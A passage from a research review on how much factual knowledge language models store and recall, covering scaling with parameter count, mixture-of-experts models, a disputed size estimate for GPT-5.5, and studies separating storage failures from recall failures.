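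The high R² is also partly due to how the test was made. Li discarded about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller model on the ladder had got them right and a larger one had got them wrong. Such questions are often ambiguous, so there was good reason to drop them, but the rule also favours questions on which size helps. Removing individual models from the fit can't correct for this, because the questions stay the same. The fit also omits some models that refused too often or that later training had damaged. OpenAI's SimpleQA provides better evidence because its questions were written independently of the ladder. Its published scores for ten open-weight models follow size almost as closely, with an R² of 0.90, though ten models is a small sample.

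### Total and active parameters

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Each layer of such a model contains a set of parameter blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks one or a few of them for each token. The model runs only the chosen experts, so it needs much less computation than its full size suggests. These models therefore have two sizes, the total number of parameters and the number active for any one token.

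Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models in Li's comparison, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters for 41%. This is probably because different tokens go to different experts, so every expert adds to what the model can store, even though only a few process each token. An expert not used for a question about Norway may store a fact needed for one about a Canadian mountain.

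The biography experiments support this explanation under controlled conditions. Allen-Zhu and Li built models with 32 experts per layer that used 8.8% of their parameters for each token. These models stored about three quarters as much as ordinary models with the same total, when they should have stored about an eleventh as much if only the active parameters counted. This is stronger evidence than the two R² figures, because most of the 41 models have between about 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and such a narrow range lowers R² even if active parameters do set how much a model knows.

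A mixture-of-experts model can therefore store a lot of knowledge yet take little compute to run. That weakens Goedecke's point about the cost of running large models, though a phone would still have to hold all the experts in memory.

### Newer and older models of the same size

Small models have improved quickly on tests of skill. Researchers have described this trend as a "densing law", in which the number of parameters needed for a given level of ability halves about every three and a half months. If the same held for facts, a new small model would soon match an old large one, and size would be a poor guide to knowledge.

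Li tested this by fitting the scores of 100 open-weight models, released between September 2023 and June 2026, to size and release date together. If the densing law applied, scores at a given size should have risen by about 1.3 points a month, or 15 points a year. The fitted rise was 0.13 points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33), so it may be zero. Even if the true rise is 0.13, a year of progress would raise scores only as much as adding about a quarter more parameters.

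The same calculation, applied to developers' published scores on other tests, shows where models improved. MMLU and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice exams in many subjects, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Test | Models | R² with size | Change per month at equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompressible Knowledge Probes | 93 | 0.91 | +0.09 points |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.90 | +0.03 points |
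| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | +0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.69 | +0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.52 | +1.99 points |

At a given size, models' scores rose by about 24 points a year on GPQA Diamond but hardly at all on the two tests of simple factual knowledge.

Li takes this to confirm that facts can't be compressed, but this goes further than the evidence. Incompressibility explains why a full model can't store more facts. The biography experiments suggest that real models are far from full, and that cleaner data or more repetition could make a model of the same size store several times as much. So developers could have produced small models that knew more, but apparently did not in these three years. They may have focused on reasoning and coding, or the improvements in data may have helped skills more than facts.

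SmolLM2's near tie with the much larger GPT-Neo 20B on PopQA suggests that the trend has not always been flat. GPT-Neo is older than any model in Li's comparison, so both results can be right, but they are a reason not to assume that the flat trend always holds.

### The dispute over GPT-5.5

If size predicts score, it should be possible to estimate a model's size from its score. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models, and the first version of Li's study, in spring 2026, used the line to estimate them. It put GPT-5.5 at about 9.7 trillion parameters, and the figure spread quickly on social media.

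Two outside researchers then reran the code and found two problems. The first was in the scoring. In that version, a model lost a point for each wrong answer, so one that guessed freely could get a negative score on the hard tiers. According to the paper, these negative scores were kept, but the code raised them to zero. This helped small models most, because they guess wrongly more often than large ones. It also flattened the fitted line, so that a high score corresponded to a much larger model. In the revised study, with the one-point penalty, raising negative scores to zero gives 16.5 points per tenfold increase in size and an estimate of 4.9 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. Leaving them negative gives 29.5 points and 1.5 trillion parameters.

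The second problem was the questions. The two researchers flagged 131 of the 1,400 as ambiguous or wrong. About a quarter of the computer scientists in the questions shared a name with another established researcher, so a model could not tell who was meant. Later surveys had overturned the answer to a question about the highest peak in Bangladesh.

With both problems corrected, their estimate for GPT-5.5 was about 1.5 trillion, with a 90% interval from roughly 260 billion to 8.3 trillion. They thought this showed how much the method's answers depend on choices that nobody had justified, and did not offer it as the true size. The study's author largely agreed, and said that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days. Other combinations of penalty, scoring rule and reference models gave estimates from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion.

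The revised version drops the penalty, so no score can be negative and there is no need to decide whether to raise negative scores. It also leaves out 89 ambiguous questions. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is now 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. That interval includes the original estimate and extends down to the replication's. Only two of the models used to fit the line have 1 trillion parameters or more, so the line is mostly extrapolation at that end.

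Dropping the penalty for wrong answers brings back the problem of refusals. The estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus models, without thinking, rise from 892 billion parameters for version 4.5 to 1.3 trillion for 4.6, then fall to 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Li attributes the decline to more frequent refusals in the later versions. A two-point penalty for wrong answers would nearly triple the estimate for Opus 4.7 and almost halve the one for GPT-4.1, which rarely refuses. Any estimate of a closed model's size therefore partly reflects how often the model refuses to answer.

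The relation between size and score among open-weight models has held up much better. Larger models score higher under every penalty and scoring rule in the revised study, with R² between 0.72 and 0.94. The two researchers who found the errors also repeated the comparison of newer and older models, allowing for differences between developers and between model families, and the trend stayed close to zero each time. Among models released since late 2023, those with ten times as many parameters have usually shown a good deal more factual knowledge on this kind of test. The results for the separate tiers are needed to tell how much of that gain comes from rare facts, where PopQA found almost none.

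A model scores on these questions only if it produces the answer, so a larger model might do better because it has stored more facts, or because it is better at recalling facts that smaller models have also stored. Letting models think before answering raised their scores by about 2 points on average, which suggests that some of the missing answers were already stored in their parameters.

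## The view that large models store most facts but often fail to recall them

A language model may fail to answer a factual question because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but failed to recall it. The first problem calls for more parameters or more training text, and the second for a better way to retrieve what is stored. Calderon and colleagues built a test that separates the two cases, which they call "empty shelves" and "lost keys".

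### What counts as storing a fact, and as knowing it

According to Wikipedia, three former members of the group Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Calderon and colleagues treat this as one fact linking a subject, Love and Money, to an object, Bobby Paterson. The subject is the name that comes first in the article. The researchers test each model on this fact in ten ways.

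Two of the tests check whether the model has stored the fact. In the first, the model gets the start of the article up to the word "bassist" and has to continue it. The passage names the other three founders but not Paterson. In the second, the model gets the same passage and is then asked for the bassist's name. The researchers added this version because chat models are trained to answer people, and may continue an unfinished text reasonably without ever reaching the name. Both tests nearly recreate the context in which the model very probably saw the name during training.

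Four more tests check knowledge, and here the model gets a question without the article:

- Two direct questions ask which bassist formed Love and Money with the former members of Friends Again. One stays close to Wikipedia's wording and the other is chattier ("the three guys from Friends Again").
- Two reversed questions ask which band Paterson formed with them, again in a formal and a chatty wording.

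The last four tests repeat these questions as multiple choice, with plausible wrong options. These include two of the other founders for the direct question, and Deacon Blue, another band, for the reversed one.

Each model answers every question eight times, and a second model marks the answers. If c answers are correct and i are incorrect, the question's score is c/(c + i). Unlike closed-book accuracy, this score leaves out refusals and partly right answers. A model that gives three correct answers, one wrong one and four refusals scores 0.75. A model passes a question if it scores above 0.5.

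A model has stored a fact if it passes at least one of the two storage tests, but it knows the fact only if it passes all four plain questions. The standard for knowing is deliberately stricter, because reproducing a fact once in any setting is good evidence that the parameters contain it, whereas a model that knows a fact should be able to answer however people ask. By these definitions, a model that completes the article correctly and names Paterson in reply to both direct questions, but answers "Deacon Blue" to the reversed ones, would have stored the fact without knowing it.

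The researchers ran the four plain questions with and without thinking. They turned thinking off for the storage tests, because a model that thinks might work out or guess an answer it hadn't stored. They then sorted each fact into one of five profiles for each model.

| Profile | Stored? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage failure | No | No | No |
| Not recalled | Yes | No | No |
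| Recalled with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Directly recalled | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Inferred | No | No | Yes |

Calderon and colleagues use "recall failure" only for facts that a model can't produce even with thinking. Here it means any stored fact that a model fails to produce when answering plain questions without thinking, including both "not recalled" and "recalled with thinking" facts. The researchers acknowledge that some "inferred" facts may be stored ones that their two storage tests missed. In the strongest models, fewer than 1% of facts are "inferred", so this hardly affects the totals.

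### How the researchers built and marked the test

The test, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did most of the work to build it. The researchers sampled the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia articles, and Gemini looked in them for names, dates and other items that would make good answers. The text before each one had to narrow the answer to one possibility without giving it away. For example, "South Africa" is a poor choice after a sentence placing the airline Airlink in Johannesburg, because a reader could fill it in without knowing anything about Airlink.

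This produced 33,709 candidates. Further checks cut them to 12,031, and the researchers took 5,000 of these, balanced across topics and kinds of answer. Gemini wrote the questions and answered them with the help of Google Search. If a search turned up several defensible answers to any of a fact's questions, the researchers dropped the fact. Many facts also failed because they had no sensible reversed question. For example, a film festival premieres many films, so asking which film premiered there has no single answer unless the question gives more detail.

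About 2,200 facts remained. The researchers then checked 237 facts for which four leading models had all failed the same question, and removed 43 as faulty. They found three errors among 50 more facts that three of the four models had got wrong. So a small share of the reported failures must come from bad questions, but ambiguity is a much smaller problem here than in the first version of Li's Incompressible Knowledge Probes.

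The researchers tested 13 models from Google's Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 families, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 families, and Google's open-weight Gemma 3 family, which they tested in four sizes. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked all of the answers, about 4.5 million in total. Because a Google model was marking Google models, the researchers had GPT-5 mark 4,160 of the same answers. The two agreed on 98.2%, and most disagreements concerned answers that Gemini had labelled partly right or not gradable, which don't affect the scores. The researchers also resampled the answers to check whether eight per question were enough, and found that the share of facts a model passed was stable to within about half a point.

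The facts were chosen because models had probably stored them, so that even small models would store enough of them to study. The measured storage rate applies to facts from the openings of Wikipedia articles, and the rate could be much lower for facts that appear only in a local newspaper.

### What the 13 models stored and recalled

The table shows percentages of all the facts for seven of the models. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the share of each model's stored facts that it directly recalled.

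| Model | Stored | Directly recalled | Recall failures | Recalled, of those stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 14% | 1% | 14% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 64% | 24% | 40% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76% | 36% | 40% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96% | 66% | 30% | 69% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 62% | 34% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 72% | 26% | 74% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly all the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 34% and 26% of them, respectively. With thinking, they still failed to recall 12% and 11%, and these failures made up about three quarters of GPT-5's errors and nearly nine tenths of Gemini 3 Pro's.

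The Gemma models are the best guide to the effect of size because they belong to one family and Google publishes their parameter counts. From the 1-billion-parameter model to the 27-billion one, storage failures fell from 85% of the facts to 23%. Recall failures rose from 14% to 40%, a level already reached at 12 billion parameters. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that size improves what a model stores more than what it can recall.

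This reading understates how much size improved recall. The smallest Gemma had few recall failures mainly because it had stored so few facts, and a model can't fail to recall a fact it hasn't stored. It directly recalled only 6% of the facts it had stored, while the largest Gemma directly recalled 47%. Size improved both storage and recall in this family. But past a certain point, storage has little room left to improve, at least on these facts, while recall still has a lot. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 had stored about the same share of the facts, and GPT-5 directly recalled slightly less.

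The exact figures depend on the pass mark of 0.5, so the researchers also tried other pass marks, from requiring a single correct answer to requiring that every gradable answer be correct. The strongest models still stored nearly all the facts, and recall failures still made up a large share of the errors.

### Rare facts

The PopQA researchers concluded that models memorise little about obscure subjects. If Calderon and colleagues are right, that conclusion no longer holds for the largest models. Like the PopQA researchers, they measured a subject's popularity by visits to its Wikipedia page. They compared facts from the most-visited fifth of their pages with facts from the least-visited fifth. The recall columns below cover only the facts that each model had stored.

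| Model | Stored, popular | Stored, rare | Recalled, popular | Recalled, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.3% | 95.8% | 82.5% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 94.5% | 84.7% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 90.7% | 77.8% | 52.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.1% | 65.4% | 56.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.2% | 31.7% | 32.9% | 17.8% |

For Gemini 3 Pro, the gap between popular and rare facts is 3.5 points in storage and about 21 points in recall. (The paper's text gives Pro a storage gap of 5 points, but its charts show that figure for Gemini 3 Flash.) Out of 100 rare facts, it failed to store about 4, and stored about 37 that it did not directly recall. Adding parameters to store those 4 would do little for its accuracy.

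The small models fit the older account much better. Gemma 3 4B had not stored about 68% of rare facts, and its gap between popular and rare facts was wider in storage than in recall, as it was for the 1-billion and 12-billion-parameter Gemmas. Apart from GPT-3, the models in the PopQA study had at most 20 billion parameters and were trained years before Gemma 3, so they may well have lacked most of the rare facts they got wrong, as the researchers who tested them believed. Calderon and colleagues claim only that in the strongest models, the main obstacle has moved from storing facts to using them.

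Calderon and colleagues also admit that page visits are an imperfect measure of how often a fact occurs in training text, as earlier work on WiTQA had found. They expect a more direct measure to make the pattern stronger.

### Reversed questions

A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't name A when given B. Researchers call this the reversal curse, and one explanation is that the model has learned the link in only one direction. Similarly, someone who has memorised a list of countries and their capitals in that order may hesitate when asked which country Vilnius is the capital of, but would pick Lithuania from a list of four.

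Calderon and colleagues found a similar pattern in the models. GPT-5 answered direct questions correctly for 83% of the facts it had stored and reversed questions for 74%. In multiple choice, where it only had to recognise the answer, it did better on reversed questions (91%) than on direct ones (86%). Every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash was clearly worse on reversed questions than on direct ones when it had to produce the answer, but nine of the 13 did better on the reversed ones in multiple choice.

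The researchers infer that the models store the link in both directions but fail to recall it in one. Multiple choice can't quite establish that, because if the options include the band Love and Money, a model can start from the band and check whether its bassist was Paterson, which is the direction it learned. Either way, the fact is in the parameters, and the model fails to recall it when asked the reversed question.

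Comparing the two directions on stored facts only could have biased the result, since the storage tests and the direct questions ask for the same answer. The direction of the question still mattered when the researchers repeated the comparison on all the facts, and separately for each kind of answer, such as people or places. In these newer models, switching between the formal and the chatty wording made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons, though Petroni and colleagues had worried that a model might fail because of how a question was worded.

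The reversed questions strongly affect the headline figures. Without thinking, GPT-5 was counted as not knowing 38% of the facts, but for nearly half of these it answered both direct questions correctly and failed only in reverse. Someone who asks a direct question, such as who played bass when Love and Money formed, wouldn't notice this failure. If knowing a fact meant answering the direct question, the share of stored facts that large models fail to recall would be a good deal smaller.

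### Other evidence that models store more than they produce

In their summary for general readers, Calderon and colleagues compare a recall failure to having a word on the tip of your tongue. People often find the word when someone gives them its first sound. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tried the equivalent on 16 open-weight models of 270 million to 72 billion parameters. They began each model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. For the question about Love and Money, that might mean supplying "Bobby" and waiting for "Paterson".

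On English questions whose answers have at least two tokens, supplying the correct first token as a hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. Larger models made fewer errors, but the share corrected was 40–50% for all but the three least accurate models. A random first token made every model less accurate, and a plausible but wrong one lowered accuracy in a check on Llama 3.1. The hint worked best when the model had nearly chosen the right token. It corrected about two thirds of errors when the model had ranked that token second to fifth, and fewer than a third when the token was outside the top thousand.

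A first token also gives away part of the answer. Someone who has never heard of the band could guess better with "Bobby" than without it. To allow for this, Sok and colleagues compared correct beginnings with wrong ones that were of the same type and equally likely beforehand. The models continued the correct beginnings more confidently, so they had some information about the answer beyond the hint. This doesn't prove they had stored every fact the hint brought out, so the "fifth to a half" is better read as an upper limit on this kind of recall failure. The models also rarely found the right beginning without the hint.

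A model may recognise a fact it can't produce because recognition takes less training. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open-weight models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, each in ten wordings. They then asked the models both to give the answer and to say whether a proposed answer was correct. Every model learned to check answers before it learned to produce them. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the ability to produce the answers collapsed, while the ability to check them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher point.

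Commercial models also needed more coverage of a fact to produce it than to recognise it. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models about stock-market closing values, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. People write far more about the stock market than about old lottery draws. When values had little coverage, the models could neither produce nor check them. With more coverage they could only check them, and with the most they could do both. This fits the finding that rare facts are stored but hard to recall. The study also gives reason for caution about treating recognition as knowledge. When the researchers changed an invented fact and trained the models on the new version, the models produced the new answer but accepted both the new and the old as correct.

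Later training can also make facts harder to recall without removing them. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that after models received further training in a single subject, their exact-match score on TriviaQA fell from 65 to 44, while their multiple-choice exam scores held steady or rose slightly. The exams cover different facts from TriviaQA, so the comparison is suggestive at best, but a model that had lost a third of its knowledge would probably have done worse on both.

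If a model stores facts that it fails to recall, training that adds no facts should be able to improve its recall. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) tested this with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever produced a rewarded answer. Rewarding correct answers that a model gave only occasionally led it to give them reliably. The method works only on facts that the model already produces once in a while.

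## Do small models really know the popular facts?

As earlier sections reported, Flan-T5-large, with 770 million parameters, correctly answered up to 80% of WiTQA's most popular questions. Gemma 3 1B, which is slightly larger and a few years newer, directly recalled about 1% of the facts in WikiProfile. Some gap is expected, because WikiProfile includes rare facts and gives credit only when a model passes all four plain questions about a fact. But this gap is so large that whether small models know the popular facts depends almost entirely on what "popular", "know" and "small" mean.

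### Popularity depends on what one counts

Page views measure how often people look up a subject, but a language model learns from what people write, and the two can be quite different. An actor in a new television series may get many page views before anyone has written much about them, while a river mentioned in thousands of documents may get few.

On WiTQA, accuracy rose steadily with Maekawa and colleagues' two counts, which are how often the subject appears and how often it appears with its relation, but not with page views. The two counts also rank questions differently, as three examples show.

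| Question | Percentile of the subject | Percentile of the subject with this relation |
|---|---|---|
| Which country is Chicago in? | 95.0 | 97.4 |
| Where did George H.W. Bush study? | 89.5 | 41.8 |
| Where did Ellen Litman study? | 10.3 | 17.9 |

WiTQA's comparison may have favoured its own subject-relation counts over page views, because it sampled questions across the whole range of those counts but did not do the same for page views.

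Gottesman and colleagues ran a better test, using PopQA, which was designed with page views in mind. They marked mentions of people, places and organisations in English Wikipedia, including indirect ones. In an article about the quarterback Josh Allen, for example, "Buffalo" sometimes means the city and sometimes the Buffalo Bills, and "the team" means the Bills. They then trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on that text alone, so they could count how often each subject and each answer appeared in the training data. The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer predicted the largest model's accuracy better than the page views of the subject, the page views of the answer, or the number of passages that mention either one. The same held for models trained on much broader collections of text.

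Simple text searches give noisier counts. When the researchers searched for every known name of an entity, ignoring capitalisation, only 27% of the passages they retrieved at the greatest depth were about the right entity.

A system can't count how often a subject and its answer occur together before answering, because the count requires the answer. Counting pairs may also favour easy questions, since an answer such as "United States" occurs alongside many subjects. Frequency also doesn't fully predict which facts a model knows. Between one stage of training and the next, the 1-billion-parameter model forgot some facts that had come up more than a thousand times and learned others that had come up fewer than ten times. Among the most frequent facts, the model did better on those that the text stated with both names than on those where it used a pronoun or a description.

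Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, used another measure of popularity, the number of statements Wikidata holds about a subject. They told each model to list every fact it knew about a subject, rather than asking specific questions, and checked the list against Wikipedia and up to 20 web pages. The table gives the share of reference facts that three models mentioned, for subjects in three bands of popularity.

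| Model | Fewer than 20 statements | 20–49 statements | 50 or more statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26.4% | 27.7% | 36.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.5% | 5.9% | 8.1% |

Popularity helped two of the models, mainly in the top band, which holds only about 5% of the subjects. It made almost no difference to Llama 4 Scout, which mentioned few facts whatever the subject's popularity. Even the subjects in the lowest band are not very obscure, because each needed a Wikipedia article of some length and at least ten Wikidata statements. None of the three models is small, but the result suggests that popularity may make little difference for a model that has learned few facts.

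An S-shaped curve would produce this pattern. *Predictable Confabulations* fits one to the quality of the scholarly references that models list from memory, on topics with anywhere from fewer than 50 published works to millions. On such a curve, a model that scores q on a scale from 0 to 1 benefits from a tenfold larger literature in proportion to q(1 − q). This is 0.25 for a model scoring 0.5, and 0.05 for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which scored 0.054. A better-covered topic should therefore help Qwen3-8B only about a fifth as much as it helps the model scoring 0.5. At the bottom of the curve, models mostly invent references in the right format. The researchers chose the S-shape because it suited their theory, and other curves might fit as well.

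On PopQA, popularity predicted which questions GPT-3 answered correctly much better than it did for the smallest models. This is a problem for the claim that small models know the popular facts. If a small model knew those facts and little else, popularity would predict its correct answers very well, probably better than it predicts a large model's. The best reply is that PopQA contains so few really common facts that a small model's accuracy is near its lowest on almost all the questions. That may well be right, but it means the claim can only be about a smaller set of very popular facts.

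### Right answers without knowledge

Mallen and colleagues, in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, detected guessing by looking at each of PopQA's 16 relations separately. If a model answers from memory, it should do better on subjects that people write about more. The models did so on questions about directors, and the trend was clearer in larger models. On questions about countries, accuracy was high but no model showed any trend with popularity, probably because the models were inferring the country from the subject's name. Accuracy on questions about sport was also high and only weakly linked to popularity.

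Some questions contain their answers. One question in EntityQuestions, the older question set, asks for the capital of the canton of Marseille-Belsunce, which is Marseille. Many of the set's questions about the capitals of obscure places are like this, so accuracy on capital questions is high for the least popular subjects, dips in the middle and rises again for the best known. Guessing from a name can also go wrong. When asked which country Pierre is in, GPT-3 answered France, but the question was about the city in South Dakota.

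Some relations have so few possible answers that a model can get questions right by guessing. The ParaConflict test set has 532 questions about which sport an athlete plays, with only 33 different answers, and 500 questions about who wrote a book, with 279 different answers. A model that has learned only which sports are common will get some of the athlete questions right, but it would get almost none of the book questions right by guessing common authors.

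The problem probably affects WiTQA's top band, though Maekawa and colleagues don't break that band down by relation. The band includes only subjects that appear with the same relation more than 1,000 times in Wikipedia's summaries. Many countries and large cities meet that threshold, but few novelists or companies do. The band may therefore lean towards questions like the one about Chicago, which a model could often answer from the name or from a general idea of where large cities are.

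A model has less room for this kind of guessing when it is asked to list facts itself, and small models do badly at this. In Giordano and Razniewski's test, Gemma 3 4B produced 5.6% of the reference facts. The references supported 27.6% of its statements, contradicted 18.1% and left the rest undecided. On a score that combines the 5.6% and 27.6% measures, Gemma 3 reached 9.3 with 4 billion parameters, 20.3 with 12 billion and 22.4 with 27 billion. The exact figures depend on another language model that judged each statement, and it agreed with people only about 80% of the time. Some of the undecided statements are also true but missing from the passages given to the judge.

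### The 80% figure

Most of the direct support for the claim comes from WiTQA. Its four small models, from 60 million to 3 billion parameters, are all versions of Flan-T5, which is Google's T5 trained further on many tasks, including question answering. Mallen and colleagues left T5 out of their experiments because its original training had already included question answering.

This objection matters for two reasons. Training on questions teaches a model to give short answers, which helps on tests that check whether the reply contains the right name. That is an advantage over models that tend to ramble, but it has little to do with knowledge. Such training may also teach the facts, because question sets from that period were full of famous people and places. In that case, Flan-T5 did store popular facts, but it learned them partly from questions and answers, so its score would be a poor guide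 to what a small model learns from ordinary text.

A broader test shows that the training did not make Flan-T5 knowledgeable in general. In *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall*, Yuan, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote questions on 134 kinds of property in 20 subject areas, from finance to literature. They chose properties likely to have a single answer and worded the questions to rule out vague answers, for example by asking for the city and state where someone was born instead of just the place. The questions are split evenly between the most-viewed and least-viewed quarters of their facts.

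Their overall scores limit how well a model can have done on the popular half. A model that got 22% of all the questions right got at most 44% of the popular half right, even if it failed every question in the other half. The table applies this calculation to models with 7 to 11 billion parameters, each of which saw ten solved examples first. As in WiTQA, a reply counted as correct if it contained the right answer.

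| Model | Parameters | All questions | Highest possible score on the popular half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL | 11 billion | 22.0% | 44% |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 23.3% | 47% |
| Falcon | 7 billion | 32.3% | 65% |
| LLaMA | 7 billion | 36.8% | 74% |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 42.6% | 85% |

The true scores must be lower, since the models will have answered some of the obscure questions correctly. So while one Flan-T5 model scored 80% on WiTQA's top band, a Flan-T5 model 14 times larger got at most 44% on facts about well-known subjects. The most likely explanation is that WiTQA's top band is a much narrower and easier set of questions.

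Yuan and colleagues' comparisons are also evidence that tuning does not inflate scores in every model. Mistral 7B's score fell from 42.6% to 30.8% after its developer trained it further to follow instructions, and the other model families they tested both with and without tuning also scored lower after it, usually by a smaller margin. However, Flan-T5's tuning includes unusually many question-and-answer tasks, which could still have helped it on the most common facts.

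The 80% should therefore count as evidence that a model with under a billion parameters can store a limited set of very common facts, but not as much evidence about famous subjects in general. Maekawa and colleagues' results support this reading. When they lowered the popularity threshold to the median of their two counts, small models without retrieval answered correctly notably less often than a search program found the right passage. The researchers concluded that small models need retrieval even for these questions.

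### Small compared with what?

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) studied what models do when a text contradicts what they have stored. Its control, which had no contradicting text, serves as a closed-book test of 31 open-weight models. Each model had to complete sentences such as "The capital of Hungary is" for 2,146 facts of six kinds. EleutherAI's Pythia models completed 13% correctly with 160 million parameters and 53% with 12 billion. The base versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, trained on over a hundred times as much text, completed 28% correctly with 600 million parameters and 64% with 14 billion.

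Accuracy varied widely between kinds of fact. Every model with 1.4 billion parameters or more correctly completed at least 85% of the sentences about capitals and official languages. But Pythia scored 0% on the authors of books at every size up to 2.8 billion parameters, and so did all four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

Popularity alone doesn't explain the difference. Country names averaged 3.58 and book titles 3.42 on the researchers' logarithmic scale of word frequency, so country names are only about one and a half times as common. But many titles consist of ordinary words, whose frequency shows little about how often people write about the book. Name frequency may therefore be the least informative measure of popularity in these studies.

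A score of exactly 0% on 500 books is also suspicious. The models had only ten tokens in which to produce the author's name, so one that began by describing the book would have failed even if it had stored the name. As a check, the researchers compared the probability each model gave to the right answer with the probability it gave to a wrong one. In every model and every category, the right answer was the more probable one at least half the time, which they took as a sign that the small models lean towards the correct author. Random guessing would also be right half the time, so this is hardly evidence for the weakest models. The safest conclusion is that the small Pythia models can't name the authors when asked, though they may have stored some of the names.

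Part of the contrast comes from the number of facts. There are only about 200 capitals, and they appear together in lists all over the web. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a toy model with 6,220 parameters, trained on capital cities, recalled all of them, while one with 1,930 parameters recalled only 8.2%. A model with 1.4 billion parameters is more than 200,000 times as large as the larger toy model. It also has to learn English and everything else in its training text, but it clearly has room for the capitals. The list of official languages is similarly short, and a country's name often reveals the answer.

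Capitals are a poor test of whether a small model knows popular facts, because there are far more well-known books, films, companies and people than capitals, and a model has to store separate information about each one.

Famous texts offer another way to test whether small models have finished learning what is popular. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, gave models fragments of many lengths from many works such as *Alice in Wonderland*, which almost every large collection of training text must contain many times over. The score was the share of fragments for which the model predicted the next token correctly. Because large models also predict ordinary prose better, Nikolić also recorded, for each fragment length, how far a model's score on famous works exceeded its score on obscure ones.

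This produced hundreds of scores for each model, which Nikolić combined into a single number, z, using the weighting that best separated the models from one another. A curve of the form

parameters = A × eᴮᶻ

then fitted 19 open-weight models with an R² of 0.95. Each equal step in z corresponds to multiplying the model's size by the same factor, much as in Li's results for factual questions. If small models had already absorbed the most popular texts, their scores would have levelled off, and nobody could read a model's size from them.

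This evidence is indirect, because reciting a novel is a different task from answering a question about it. *Alice in Wonderland* has some 27,000 words, far more than a small model needs to store to know who wrote it. Still, the result counts against a simple version of the claim, that frequent repetition is enough for even a small model to learn something and that extra size mainly helps with less common material. Bigger models keep learning more of the popular material when there is enough of it.

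### Small models since 2025

Gottesman and colleagues compared their own models with other open models of similar size on PopQA, rewording each question as a sentence to complete. They reported one score for all the questions and another for those whose subject and answer often occur together in Wikipedia.

| Model | All of PopQA | Subject and answer often occur together |
|---|---|---|
| LMEnt, up to 1 billion parameters | 7.4% | 66% |
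| Pythia 1.4B | 8.7% | 67% |
| OLMo 1B | 10.4% | 66% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 13.9% | 74% |
| SmolLM 1.7B | 14.9% | 73% |

These results are probably the best evidence that small models know the popular facts. Models with 1 to 2 billion parameters got about two thirds to three quarters of the frequent facts right, without the special training that complicates Flan-T5's score. The other models' developers used 20 to several thousand times as much training text as Gottesman and colleagues, yet the scores on frequent facts differ by only eight points. The overall scores differ by a factor of two, which Gottesman and colleagues attribute mostly to rare facts.

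The frequent facts can make up at most 11% of PopQA's questions, because the LMEnt model got 66% of them right but only 7.4% of all the questions. Even on these facts, the small models got at least a quarter wrong, and some of their correct answers were probably guesses about countries or sports.

The figures also depend on how researchers ask the questions. Gottesman and colleagues reported 14.9% for SmolLM with 1.7 billion parameters, while Feldman and colleagues reported 24.0% for SmolLM2 at the same size. Differences of a few points between small models in different studies therefore mean little.

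*Beyond Math and Code* (2026) reports how much PopQA accuracy rose in somewhat larger models after extra training with rewards based on a text corpus. It splits the questions into four equal groups by popularity. The table shows the gains, in percentage points, for the four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

| Model | Least popular quarter | Most popular quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.3 | 11.9 |
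| Qwen3 4B | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.5 | 8.8 |

Each model gained most on the most popular quarter. So did two models with 13 and 14 billion parameters, which gained about 20 points there. A model that already answered nearly all the popular questions could not have improved this much. The gains also fit the view that models store facts they fail to recall, because models should have stored more of the popular facts, and better recall would help most with those. But the extra training may also have taught the models some new facts, and the gains alone don't distinguish better recall from new learning.

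The WikiProfile results for Gemma 3 4B suggest the same mixture. The model directly recalled only about 18% of the facts about the most-visited subjects, by a strict standard that includes reversed questions. As far as the tests could show, it had not stored 44% of those facts, so rephrasing the question would not help with them.

### The claim that survives

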